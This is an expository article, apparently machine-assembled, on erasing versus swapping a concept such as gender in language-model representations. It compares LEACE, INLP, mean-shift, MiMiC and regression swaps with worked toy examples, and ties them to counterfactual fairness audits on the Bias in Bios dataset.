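# Swapping a concept in a model's representation instead of erasing it

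## Representations, concepts, and the difference between erasing and swapping

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers and then computes with those vectors. Researchers can therefore change how a model behaves by editing a vector, without changing the text or the model's weights. One family of edits, concept erasure, removes a property such as the gender of the person a text describes. Another, concept swapping, gives the property a different value. For example, it tries to produce the vector the model would have computed if the same text had described a woman instead of a man.

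In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) ran both edits on the biography of a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax. The original mentions a place on the Super Lawyers list for 2017–2018 and continues with "He is admitted to practice". They computed the biography's vector, edited it, and used a second model, a decoder, to turn the result back into English. Swapping the gender from male to female produced a text about "Ms. Wax", whom "her peers" had selected. Erasing gender produced a text that kept the name Barry Wax and began its second sentence with "His practice focuses on".

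Erasure can succeed and still leave that pronoun in the text, because it guarantees only that a certain class of classifiers can no longer find gender in the vectors. A decoder writing an English biography will usually still use some pronoun, and the method doesn't determine which. The swapped text also changes the year of the award to 2016, probably because of the decoder. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, warns that the decoder often alters numbers and places.

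### Directions and probes

A representation is the vector that a model computes for a text at a given layer. BERT-base, an early language model, has twelve layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Avitan and colleagues average the vectors of a biography's words to get a single vector for the whole text. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token's vector for GPT-2 and Llama 2.

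Most editing methods assume that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the space, not necessarily to any one of the 768 numbers, so that moving a vector along that direction changes the concept and little else. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) still relies on it to justify erasing political inclination from language models' representations.

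A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from representations. A linear probe for gender has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. It computes $w^\top h + b$ for a representation $h$ and predicts "male" if the result is positive and "female" otherwise, so a flat boundary separates the two predictions. High accuracy means that the concept can be predicted from the representations. The main finding of *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) is that high accuracy does not mean the model uses the concept.

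Word vectors encode gender in more than one direction. Early work removed the direction from "she" to "he", sometimes using a few similar pairs as well. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) instead learns the directions from data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for gender, then projects every vector onto the probe's decision boundary, where the probe's score carries no information. It repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no new probe does better than guessing the majority class. A linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy after ten hand-picked directions were removed, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

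### When a linear classifier has nothing to find

The closed-form methods replace this loop with statistics of the two groups. Here $H$ is the representation of a random text and $C$ is its concept value. The mean of a group is the average of its vectors and gives the group's centre. The covariance describes the group's shape. It is a square table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together within the group.

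$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}[H \mid C=c], \qquad \Sigma_c = \mathbb{E}[HH^\top \mid C=c] - \mu_c\mu_c^\top$$

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that representations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss on it than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one uses. They prove that this holds exactly when the mean representation is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the concept label.

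If the groups have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant one under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output on a group depends only on the group's mean, so by convexity its expected loss is at least what it would be if every point were at its group's mean. When the means are equal, this puts all the points in the same place, where the predictor gives a single output that a constant predictor can match. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to a constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss.

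The theorem has two limits as a test of erasure. First, it concerns a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose nine tenths of one group sit at −1 and the rest at 9, while nine tenths of the other sit at 1 and the rest at −9. Both means are zero, yet a cut at zero sorts 90% of the points correctly. Second, the theorem does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that after 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

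### Erasing with LEACE

Many edits make the means equal. Sending every vector to zero does it, and destroys everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the standard choice because it is the smallest edit that works. Among all affine maps, meaning a matrix $P$ followed by a shift $b$, it solves

$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PH + b - H\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PH+b,\,C)=0,$$

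and the solution has a closed form:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} Q\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[H]).$$

Working from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean from the point. The matrix $W$ then whitens the result, rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. $Q$ keeps only the part in the subspace correlated with the concept. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the last step subtracts the result from the original point.

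With two concept values, LEACE moves every point parallel to the line joining the two group means. In a two-dimensional example, two groups of equal size, men and women, have means (2, 1) and (−2, 1). If the coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE moves a man at (3, 5) to (0, 5) and sets everyone else's first coordinate to 0 too. If the first coordinate instead tends to rise by 0.25 for each unit increase in the second, LEACE preserves that predictable part and moves the man to (1, 5). The group means still coincide after the edit, and the edit is smaller. LEACE is therefore generally not the perpendicular projection that earlier methods used. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common method of subtracting a vector's component along the mean difference agrees with LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance, which real representations rarely have.

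Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (18 tags) from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable.

### Swapping is a different request

A swap is a map $f_{c \to c'}$ that takes a representation with the source value $c$ and returns what the representation would be under the target value $c'$. The simplest swap adds the difference between the group means. In the toy space that difference is (−4, 0), so the man at (3, 5) moves to (−1, 5). His first coordinate was one unit above the men's mean and is now one unit above the women's mean. Erasure would have set that coordinate to 0, which is typical of neither group, and discarded his offset from the mean. A more careful swap, such as MiMiC, matches the target group's covariance as well as its mean.

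This kind of shift moves the group as a whole but doesn't guarantee that each member crosses the old boundary. For example, a man at (5, 1) moves to (1, 1), which is still on the male side. Some women may also be on that side.

The result also depends on whether one group moves or both. If only the men's vectors move, the two means coincide and a freshly trained linear probe can't recover the labels, just as after LEACE, although a probe trained before the edit will now classify most of the moved vectors as female. If both groups change places, a fresh probe recovers the original labels as easily as before. Gaintseva and colleagues write the two-way exchange as a constraint, $\mathrm{Cov}(f(H), C) = -\mathrm{Cov}(H, C)$, where erasure has zero on the right-hand side. Their smallest edit under that constraint sends (3, 5) to (−3, 5), which turns a man more male than average into a woman more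 female than average. Whether (−3, 5) or (−1, 5) is the right counterpart depends on what the swap is meant to mean, which can't be derived from the algebra.

Steering is the broader practice of pushing representations towards a behaviour. Engineers usually add a multiple of the mean difference, $h + \alpha s$, and raise $\alpha$ until the output has enough of the wanted quality. With $s = (-4, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, this is the same sum as the simple swap. With $\alpha = 3$, the man ends at (−9, 5), perhaps beyond any real woman in the data. The result may be emphatically feminine text, which is fine for some purposes, but it no longer estimates what this biography would have been. A swap is meant to provide that estimate, which distinguishes it from steering even when the arithmetic is the same, although Singh and colleagues call their maps "steering functions" even where they use them as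 swaps. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the distinction using Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which asking what happens after an intervention is a weaker question than asking how a given sentence would have read under it.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests erasing and adding a concept both separately and together. It uses pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts that share a relation but require different concepts. The full swap removes the first concept's component from the model's internal vector and adds the direction of the second. One control only deletes, another only adds, and a third adds a random direction of the same size. With the paper's main method, the full swap brought the other prompt's answer into the model's ten most likely words and pushed the original answer out of them in 15.7%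 to 59.4% of trials.

The choice between erasing and swapping a concept depends on what the model is meant to do. Erasing gender may be suitable for a hiring classifier that should ignore it. But erasing toxicity from a text generator's representations removes the distinction between toxic and harmless text without making the output polite. Singh and colleagues argue from the definition of erasure that the rate of toxic output could even rise, though they did not test erasure in their toxicity experiment. They tested maps towards the non-toxic group on GPT-2 large, applying them at each step to vectors that lay nearer the toxic mean. The proportion of completions that an automatic classifier labelled toxic fell from 0.25 to 0.16 when they matched means, and to 0.09 when they also matched covariances. Some methods that retrain the model or compute gradients during generation reduced toxicity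 further.

### Biographies and the TPR gap

Much of the evidence on gender comes from one dataset, *Bias in Bios*, which is also the source of the Barry Wax text. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it by searching a public web crawl for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. Some of the pages have since vanished, so later experiments use slightly different totals, such as 393,423 for INLP.

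The gender label is binary because it comes from the pronouns, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that it erases people who fit neither value. One reason to edit the representation and not just the words is that text still carries information about gender after the explicit markers are removed. When the researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", a neural network still predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time on a balanced sample, where chance is 50%.

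Their measure of bias is the TPR gap. The true positive rate (TPR) for a gender and an occupation is the proportion of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier assigns to it, and the gap is the difference between the genders. For surgeons, with a classifier that uses only which words occur:

- women recognised as surgeons: 54.5%; men recognised as surgeons: 71%
- TPR gap for women = 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165

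Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognises as surgeons, so a recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse. Later papers combine the gaps for all occupations into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This number doesn't show which gender the classifier recognises less often in each occupation, and it gives small occupations the same weight as large ones.

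### From erasing to swapping

INLP made erasure a routine tool in 2020, and *Amnesic Probing* (2021) used it to find out what a model relies on by removing a property and observing how the predictions change. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced the first linear swap in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). They used the directions that INLP finds, but flipped a vector's component along them instead of deleting it. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found that a single projection based on the group means could remove gender information about as well as INLP's many projections. LEACE gave a closed-form solution for the smallest edit that achieves linear erasure in 2023, and Singh and colleagues derived closed-form swaps in 2024. LEACE remains the reference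 point for erasure, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) still states linear erasure in its terms. The formulation of swapping is less settled. Singh and colleagues matched one group's statistics to the other's, whereas Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) treated swapping as an optimisation problem of its own, with the objective of reversing or redirecting the link between representation and label.

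## Deciding which counterfactual the swap should produce

Suppose someone asks for the biography of the lawyer Barry Wax, "but of a woman". One answer changes the name and pronouns but keeps every fact about the career. Another describes the career this person would have had as a woman, perhaps with a different specialty or no law degree. The two texts have different vectors, so whoever computes the swap has to choose between them before picking a formula.

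### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's theory of causation can make the request precise. It starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In a small graph for biographies, gender has arrows to the pronouns, the first name and the profession, the last because schools and employers treat women and men differently. All three have arrows to the text. Each variable also depends on background facts that the graph leaves out, such as talent, luck and the parents' taste in names.

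Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the procedure:

1. Abduction: infer the background facts from what one observes about this person.
2. Action: set gender to the target value, whatever would normally have determined it.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on gender, using the same background facts.

In an invented example, profession depends on gender and on a background score that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Men become surgeons if they score above 0.8, women only if they score above 0.9, and everyone else becomes a nurse. A male surgeon must therefore have a score between 0.8 and 1. With gender set to female and the score unchanged, he would still be a surgeon if the score is above 0.9, so the procedure returns surgeon or nurse, each with probability one half. In general, the answer is a probability distribution because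 what we observe about a person doesn't always determine the background facts, as De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*.

### Direct and total swaps

A direct swap of gender changes the name and pronouns but keeps the profession. A total swap lets everything that gender influences change, including the profession. Profession is a mediator, meaning that gender affects it and it in turn affects the text. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, use the terms "ceteris paribus" and "mutatis mutandis" for much the same distinction. The same software can often do both. For example, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses a single image generator, keeping the mediators at their observed values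 for direct edits and letting them change for total edits.

A bias audit usually calls for the direct swap. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) quotes a 1996 US court ruling on employment discrimination, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different sex and "everything else had been the same". Pearl expresses this as the change in how many men would get hired if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The direct swap is also preferable for an occupation classifier because a total swap turns some surgeons into nurses. The classifier is then correct to answer "nurse", so a changed prediction is no longer a sign of bias.

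The total swap is suited to measuring how much difference gender makes overall, including through its social effects. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a synthetic set of job applicants' personal statements in which gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through mediators such as education and work experience. They changed the gender, recomputed the mediators and had GPT-4o write the new statement from the same template and persona. They measured effects by summing the absolute changes in the probabilities of the ratings. By this measure, the true effect of gender was 0.37, while a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 model's predictions moved by 0.36 and GPT-4o's by 0.21. If they had made a direct swap in the same graph, the true effect would have been zero, because gender has no direct arrow to the rating. A shift of 0.36 would then have been a sign of bias instead of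 a nearly perfect result.

It is hard to guess what else would have changed. Toker and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the statements under four different instructions, and compared the effects these edits implied with those of the total swaps. The instruction to hold every other concept fixed had a slightly lower average error (0.54) than the one that let mediators vary (0.57), although they call the latter the best of the four. Letting the model change mediators, such as a person's career, apparently did not help.

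An auditor can also choose a counterfactual in between. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines discrimination as an effect that travels along particular paths in the graph, so an auditor has to say which paths are unfair. Kusner and colleagues use the example of university admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply to more competitive courses. An auditor would hold the choice of course fixed if they regard it as the applicant's own, and let it change if they think discrimination shaped it.

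### What counterfactual fairness asks for

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor $\hat{Y}$ counterfactually fair if, for a person with features $x$ and protected attribute $a$, changing the attribute to any other value $a'$ leaves the distribution of predictions as it was:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction after Pearl's three steps have set the attribute to $a'$. Both sides use background facts inferred from the real person. The features are recomputed after the change, so the test uses a total swap. The simplest way to pass is to predict only from variables that the attribute does not affect. Even a perfect occupation classifier fails the test if gender affects profession.

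Direct and total tests can give opposite results, as in this simplified version of an example from Kusner and colleagues. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more, but drive no worse than anyone else. Let $A$ be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, let $U$ be aggressiveness, and let the taste for red cars be $X = A + U$. One insurer charges in proportion to $X$, and another charges in proportion to $X - A$. If we change a customer's race but keep the taste for red cars fixed, only the second insurer's price changes. If we let the taste change too, only the first insurer's price changes. The second insurer meets Kusner and colleagues' definition because its price depends only on aggressiveness.

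Later authors don't always use the term this way. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as an unchanged decision when "all other attributes remain constant", which is the direct test. Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that holds chosen variables at their actual values, but it is a separate definition. Anyone who claims a swap shows that a classifier is counterfactually fair should therefore say which variables the swap held fixed.

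Some critics doubt that the total question has a clear meaning. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects that causal graphs treat sex as something that would stay the same without its links to, for example, career objectives. If those social facts are part of what it means to be a woman, we can't change gender first and then work out the consequences. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. A direct swap largely avoids this problem because it concerns the words of a text rather than a person's life. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) defends its method this way. It replaces only identity words, and reports that a baseline classifier gave "Some people are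 gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

### Matching the groups does not match the individuals

Most swap methods use two groups of texts and change the source group's representations to resemble the target group's. Matching the groups does not determine which text in one group corresponds to which text in the other.

Suppose a representation has a single coordinate. The source group follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, written $N(-1, 1)$, and the target group follows $N(1, 1)$. Adding 2 to every source value produces the target distribution exactly. So does reflecting every value about 0, because the normal distribution is symmetric. But the two maps can send the same text to different places. A text at −1.5 starts half a unit below the source mean. The shift moves it to 0.5, half a unit below the target mean, while the reflection moves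 it to 1.5, half a unit above the target mean.

Each map belongs to a causal model that fits the data perfectly. Let $g$ be −1 for the source value and 1 for the target value, and let $U$ follow $N(0,1)$. The model $H = g + U$ gives the shift, and $H = g(1 + U)$ gives the reflection. Both models predict the same distribution of $H$ for each value of $g$, so neither an experiment that assigned $g$ at random nor a probe applied to the swapped representations as a group could distinguish the models. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, builds a similar pair of models for a medical trial and calls the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without a given dose.

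When the input is text, we can sometimes check which value a direct swap should produce. We can rewrite a biography with a new name and new pronouns, run the model on it and see whether the coordinate moves to 0.5 or 1.5. We can't check a total swap this way, because no one can observe the career that the person would have had.

### Choosing a pairing without a causal model

De Lara and colleagues propose choosing the pairing directly. Their transport-based counterfactual model is a set of pairings, one for each pair of concept values. The pairings must reproduce the target group's distribution, leave a text unchanged when its concept value stays the same, and give the same pairs in both directions. Many pairings meet these requirements, including random matching. They recommend optimal transport, which selects the pairing with the smallest average squared distance between partners. In the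 example above, the average squared distance is 4 for the shift and 8 for the reflection, so optimal transport selects the shift.

One argument for optimal transport is that a counterfactual should be the most similar case in which the change holds. Another is that optimal transport preserves rank in one dimension, so someone at the 70th percentile of one group goes to the 70th percentile of the other. De Lara and colleagues used the measurements of 247 men and 260 women to estimate what Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, would have measured as a woman, and got 177 cm and 59 kg. Changing only the gender label would have produced a 190 cm woman, who would be very unusual in the data.

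They also prove when this pairing agrees with the causal one. The main conditions are:

- None of the features causes the concept, and no hidden factor affects both.
- A person's features and concept value together determine the relevant background facts. The surgeon example violates this condition.
- The causal map is the gradient of a convex function, which in one dimension means that it preserves order. The reflection violates this one.

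The distributions must also have densities and finite variances. Linear models where the background facts are additive noise meet the third condition automatically, and their causal counterfactual is a constant shift. The conditions are harder to defend for web biographies, since both gender and profession may affect who has a page.

The main objection is that nothing in the data shows that the nearest partner is the right one, and De Lara and colleagues admit there is no quantitative rule for choosing a pairing. Which partner is nearest also depends on the units. When the two groups differ in shape, stretching one axis can change the pairs, and the axes of a neural network's representation have no natural units.

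A more practical problem is that matching whole groups also carries over every other difference between them. Suppose that 20% of the men's biographies and 5% of the women's describe surgeons, and that the representations reveal the profession. Any map that reproduces the women's distribution must change the profession of at least three quarters of the male surgeons. Some of that difference may come from how the biographies were collected rather than from gender. *Text-Transport* (2023) makes a related distinction between the isolated effect of optimism in a text and its natural effect, which includes the positive emotion that tends to accompany it. One can get a direct swap from group statistics by fitting the map separately within each profession, which keeps the profession unchanged.

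Fernandes Machado and colleagues use a known causal graph to transport one variable at a time in causal order, matching each person's rank among people whose earlier variables have the corresponding values. This can recover causal maps that ordinary optimal transport misses, but no one has a causal graph for the 768 coordinates of a BERT vector. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, reject fixed one-to-one pairings for text because nothing about how people write texts justifies one. They keep the part of the vector that carries no linear information about the concept, treat the rest as random given the target value, and replace it with its average, so two texts that differ only in the replaced part get the same swapped representation.

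### Values, texts and labels that do not fit

When a concept has more than two values, a swap has to specify which value to change it to. Lemberger and Saillenfest work with restaurant reviews in which the food is rated positive, negative or unknown, and with versions that people had rewritten. A classifier's predicted rating rose by 1.83 stars on average when the food went from negative to positive, but by only 0.93 when it went from negative to unknown. Whoever designs the swap also has to decide whether "unknown", meaning the food is not mentioned, counts as a value.

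The number of pairings also grows with the number of values, from one for two values to three for three and ten for five. These pairings may be inconsistent with each other, because De Lara and colleagues' definition doesn't require a swap from white to Black and then to Asian American to give the same result as a direct swap from white to Asian American.

Sometimes the swapped text makes no sense, or shouldn't get the same prediction as the original. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", which names the wrong place of worship. Garg and colleagues argue that a toxicity classifier need not treat "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike, because only the first uses an identity word as an insult. They analysed non-toxic comments separately, on the assumption that such cases are rarer there. In biographies, the difficult cases include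 phrases such as "the first woman to chair the department". A human editor would notice the problem, but a swap formula returns a vector for any input without warning. Lemberger and Saillenfest consider it an advantage that their method works where no rewritten text could exist, but in those cases there is no real counterfactual to check the result against.

Binary gender labels cause a different problem. A swap fitted to the pronoun-based labels of *Bias in Bios* learns the difference between pages that use "he" and pages that use "she". It has no target value for people who use "they", and its results don't show how a classifier treats them. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a finding that 94.8% of papers on automated gender recognition treat gender as binary.

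### What to write down first

For an audit of an occupation classifier, the record might look like this:

- **Values:** from "he" to "she" and the reverse, as used on the page. Count and leave out biographies with other pronouns.
- **What changes:** first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr".
- **What stays:** occupation, employer, education and dates.
- **Borderline facts:** a degree from a women's college stays, even if the result is odd, because it is part of the person's education.
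- **Data for the map:** men and women in the same occupation, so that the map doesn't learn differences between occupations.
- **Pairing:** one counterpart per text, chosen by smallest squared distance in the model's own coordinates.
- **Exclusions:** texts that make no sense with the other value, listed before anyone sees the classifier's predictions.
- **Check:** a few hundred biographies rewritten by hand under the same rules, with the largest acceptable error fixed in advance.

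## Computing a swap from the statistics of the two groups

The simplest swaps require no rewritten texts. One collects some texts with the source value and others with the target value, runs the language model on all of them, and fits a formula to the two groups of vectors. Three such formulas, the mean shift, MiMiC and the regression swap, can give three different results for the same text because each makes a different assumption about how the concept changes a vector.

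An invented example with two coordinates illustrates this. The first coordinate separates the two concept values, and the second measures how technical the wording is. The source group has mean (−1, 0) and a variance of 1 in both coordinates. The target group has mean (1, 0) and variances of 1 and 4, so its standard deviation in how technical the wording is is twice the source group's. The coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, and the groups are the same size. The text to swap is at (−1.5, 1).

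### The mean shift

The mean shift adds the target mean and subtracts the source mean:

$$f(h) = h + \mu_{c'} - \mu_c.$$

Here the difference is (2, 0), so the text moves to (0.5, 1). Fitting the method requires computing two averages, and applying it requires one addition per text. For a BERT vector, the whole map consists of 768 numbers.

Researchers were already steering models with mean differences when Singh and colleagues gave a justification for the method. Among affine maps that edit only the source group and give it the target mean, shifting every vector by the difference in means makes the smallest mean squared change. In the example, any such map has to move the group by (2, 0) on average. Moving texts by different amounts adds to the mean squared change, so the minimum is 4, reached by moving every text by exactly (2, 0). If the source vectors don't vary at all in some direction,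 other maps do equally well, but they differ from the shift only on texts unlike any in the source group.

A nonlinear probe can still distinguish the shifted texts from real target texts, although a linear probe can't. The shifted texts have a variance of 1 in the second coordinate, while the target texts have a variance of 4. If both groups follow normal distributions, a classifier that labels a text real whenever its second coordinate is more than about 1.36 from zero is right 66% of the time. The mean shift therefore suits a concept that adds the same vector to every text, leaving the variance unchanged.

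### MiMiC

MiMiC, short for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals", matches the covariance as well. It computes $f(h) = Wh + b$ with

$$W = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{c'}\,\Sigma_c^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_{c'} - W\mu_c.$$

The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the covariance when multiplied by itself. The formula can be rewritten as $f(h) = \mu_{c'} + W(h - \mu_c)$, which multiplies the text's offset from the source mean by $W$ and adds the result to the target mean. If both covariances are diagonal, $W$ multiplies each coordinate of the offset by the target group's standard deviation divided by the source group's. In the example, $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ and $b = (2, 0)$, so the text moves to (0.5, 2). It is still one standard deviation more technical than average, now measured against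 the target group instead of the source group.

Fitting the map requires two covariance matrices and a few matrix square roots, and the computation for the square roots grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. For 768 coordinates, $W$ has 589,824 entries, and fitting it still takes little computation compared with running a language model.

Many other matrices produce the target covariance. For example, $W = \mathrm{diag}(-1, 2)$ with $b = (0, 0)$ gives the source group the right mean and covariance, but it reflects the first coordinate and sends the text to (1.5, 2). Singh and colleagues overlook this in their proof. They treat the covariance condition as if it alone determined $W$, and conclude that minimising the change is irrelevant. Their formula is still the right one, because it has the smallest mean squared change of all the maps that meet the condition. In the example, that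 change is 5, compared with 9 for the reflection. MiMiC thus relies on the same assumption as optimal transport, that the nearest suitable counterpart is the right one.

When both groups follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, MiMiC is exactly the optimal transport map from one to the other. An affine map turns a normal distribution into a normal distribution, which its mean and covariance fully determine, so the swapped group has exactly the target distribution. The average squared distance between texts and their counterparts depends on the two means and covariances, which are fixed, and on how closely the counterparts' offsets line up with the originals. They line up best when $W$ only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes, without rotating or reflecting. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) derives the map this way and notes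 that it reduces to the mean shift when the two covariances are equal. *SAKE* (2025), a method for changing facts a language model has learned, uses the same kind of closed-form map.

### What MiMiC guarantees without normal distributions

The map still matches the mean and covariance whatever the shape of the groups, provided both covariances have full rank. It also still does so with the smallest possible mean squared change, because that change depends only on the means, the covariances and the correlations between original and swapped vectors.

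Earlier work had found that word vectors could keep clustering by gender after debiasing. Singh and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution, two random texts from the swapped group are on average as far apart after MiMiC, in squared distance, as a random swapped text and a random target text. In the example, both averages are 10. After the mean shift they are 4 and 7, so the swapped texts are still closer on average to one another than to target texts. This result concerns averages over whole groups, and Singh and colleagues note that small neighbourhoods may still reveal the concept.

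MiMiC can put swapped texts where there are no real target texts. Suppose half of the target texts have a second coordinate of 2 and the other half −2, perhaps because they come from scientific journals and from fan sites. The mean is still 0 and the variance still 4, so MiMiC computes the same map as before. If the source group is normal, 38% of the swapped texts end up with a second coordinate between −1 and 1, where there are no target texts. A probe could easily detect these texts, and a decoder might not decode them sensibly.

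### MiMiC+

Avitan and colleagues also use a stronger version, MiMiC+, which applies MiMiC and then pushes further along the line between the means:

$$f^{+}(h) = f(h) + \alpha\,(\mu_{c'} - \mu_c), \qquad \alpha \ge 0.$$

*Intervention Lens* prints the difference the other way round, as source mean minus target mean. With its setting of $\alpha = 2$, that would move the text to (−3.5, 2), deeper into the source group than it started. The intended direction is evidently the one in the formula above, because the paper describes the step as a further push, and its male-to-female edit of the Barry Wax biography produces a "Ms. Barry" who handles child custody cases.

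With the intended sign, the text moves to (4.5, 2) and the swapped group's mean moves to (5, 0), four units past the target mean. Because the means no longer match, a linear probe could tell the swapped texts from real ones, so MiMiC+ is a form of steering rather than a swap.

### The regression swap

Lemberger and Saillenfest start from erasure. With two concept values, they split each vector into a part $h_\parallel$ along the line joining the two means and a part $h_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has the same mean in both groups and so carries no linear information about the concept. They keep it and predict the other part from it, using a linear regression fitted only on texts with the target value:

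$$f(h) = h_\perp + B_{c'}h_\perp + d_{c'}.$$

In the example, $h_\perp$ is the second coordinate. Among target texts, it doesn't help predict the first coordinate, so the regression predicts that coordinate's mean, 1, and the text moves to (1, 1). If the first coordinate tended to rise by 0.25 for each unit of technicality in the target group, the text would move to (1.25, 1).

With two concept values, the fit takes little compute because the regression predicts only one number per text. Lemberger and Saillenfest fit the regression by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, and they use the perpendicular projection instead of LEACE's slanted one. A concept with more values requires one regression per target value. Five values therefore require five regressions, whereas MiMiC requires a separate map for each of the 20 ordered pairs.

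A least-squares fit gives the swapped group the same mean as the target group, but not the same covariance. In the example, every swapped text has a first coordinate of exactly 1, while real target texts vary around 1.

The method comes with a causal model, in which the concept $C$ and the perpendicular part together determine the parallel part:

$$H_\perp = \mu_\perp + U_\perp, \qquad H_\parallel = B_C H_\perp + d_C + U_C.$$

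The $U$ terms are random noise with mean zero, with a separate term for each concept value. Pearl's first step, abduction, infers the noise from the observed text. The text's first coordinate is −1.5 and the source regression predicts −1, so the noise for the source value is −0.5. The noise for the target value is a different variable, and the text gives no information about it. The counterfactual first coordinate is therefore random, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the swap returns the mean.

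If both concept values shared one noise term, the −0.5 would carry over and the answer would be (0.5, 1), the same as the mean shift's. The two methods therefore differ in whether they keep a text's own position along the concept direction when the concept changes. Lemberger and Saillenfest discard it because they see no mechanism in the writing of texts that would preserve it, but there may be one. The position might partly reflect how many pronouns a biography contains. A person who rewrites a biography with ten pronouns produces another with ten, but the regression swap would give it the same first coordinate as an equally technical biography with only one.

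The model also assumes that the concept has no effect on the perpendicular part, so that part should have the same distribution in both groups. The projection guarantees only that the means are equal. The example violates the assumption because the second coordinate has a variance of 1 in one group and 4 in the other.

### Choosing between the answers

The table shows what each edit does to the example text and to the whole source group. LEACE, the erasure method, sets the first coordinate to zero.

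| Edit | Text at (−1.5, 1) moves to | Mean of the edited source group | Variances of the edited source group | Mean squared change in the source group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| MiMiC | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| MiMiC+ with $\alpha = 2$ | (4.5, 2) | (5, 0) | 1 and 4 | 37 |
| Regression swap | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 5 |
| LEACE | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 and 1 | 2 |

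Changing the text the least doesn't make a method better, since doing nothing would change it even less. Whether the second coordinate should be 1 or 2 depends on why the target texts vary more. If the concept itself makes technical texts more technical and plain ones plainer, the offset should be doubled, as it is in MiMiC. If the target group merely contains a wider range of professions, a direct swap should leave the wording as technical as it was, and the doubling in MiMiC only reflects how the dataset was composed.

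### Knowing which texts to swap

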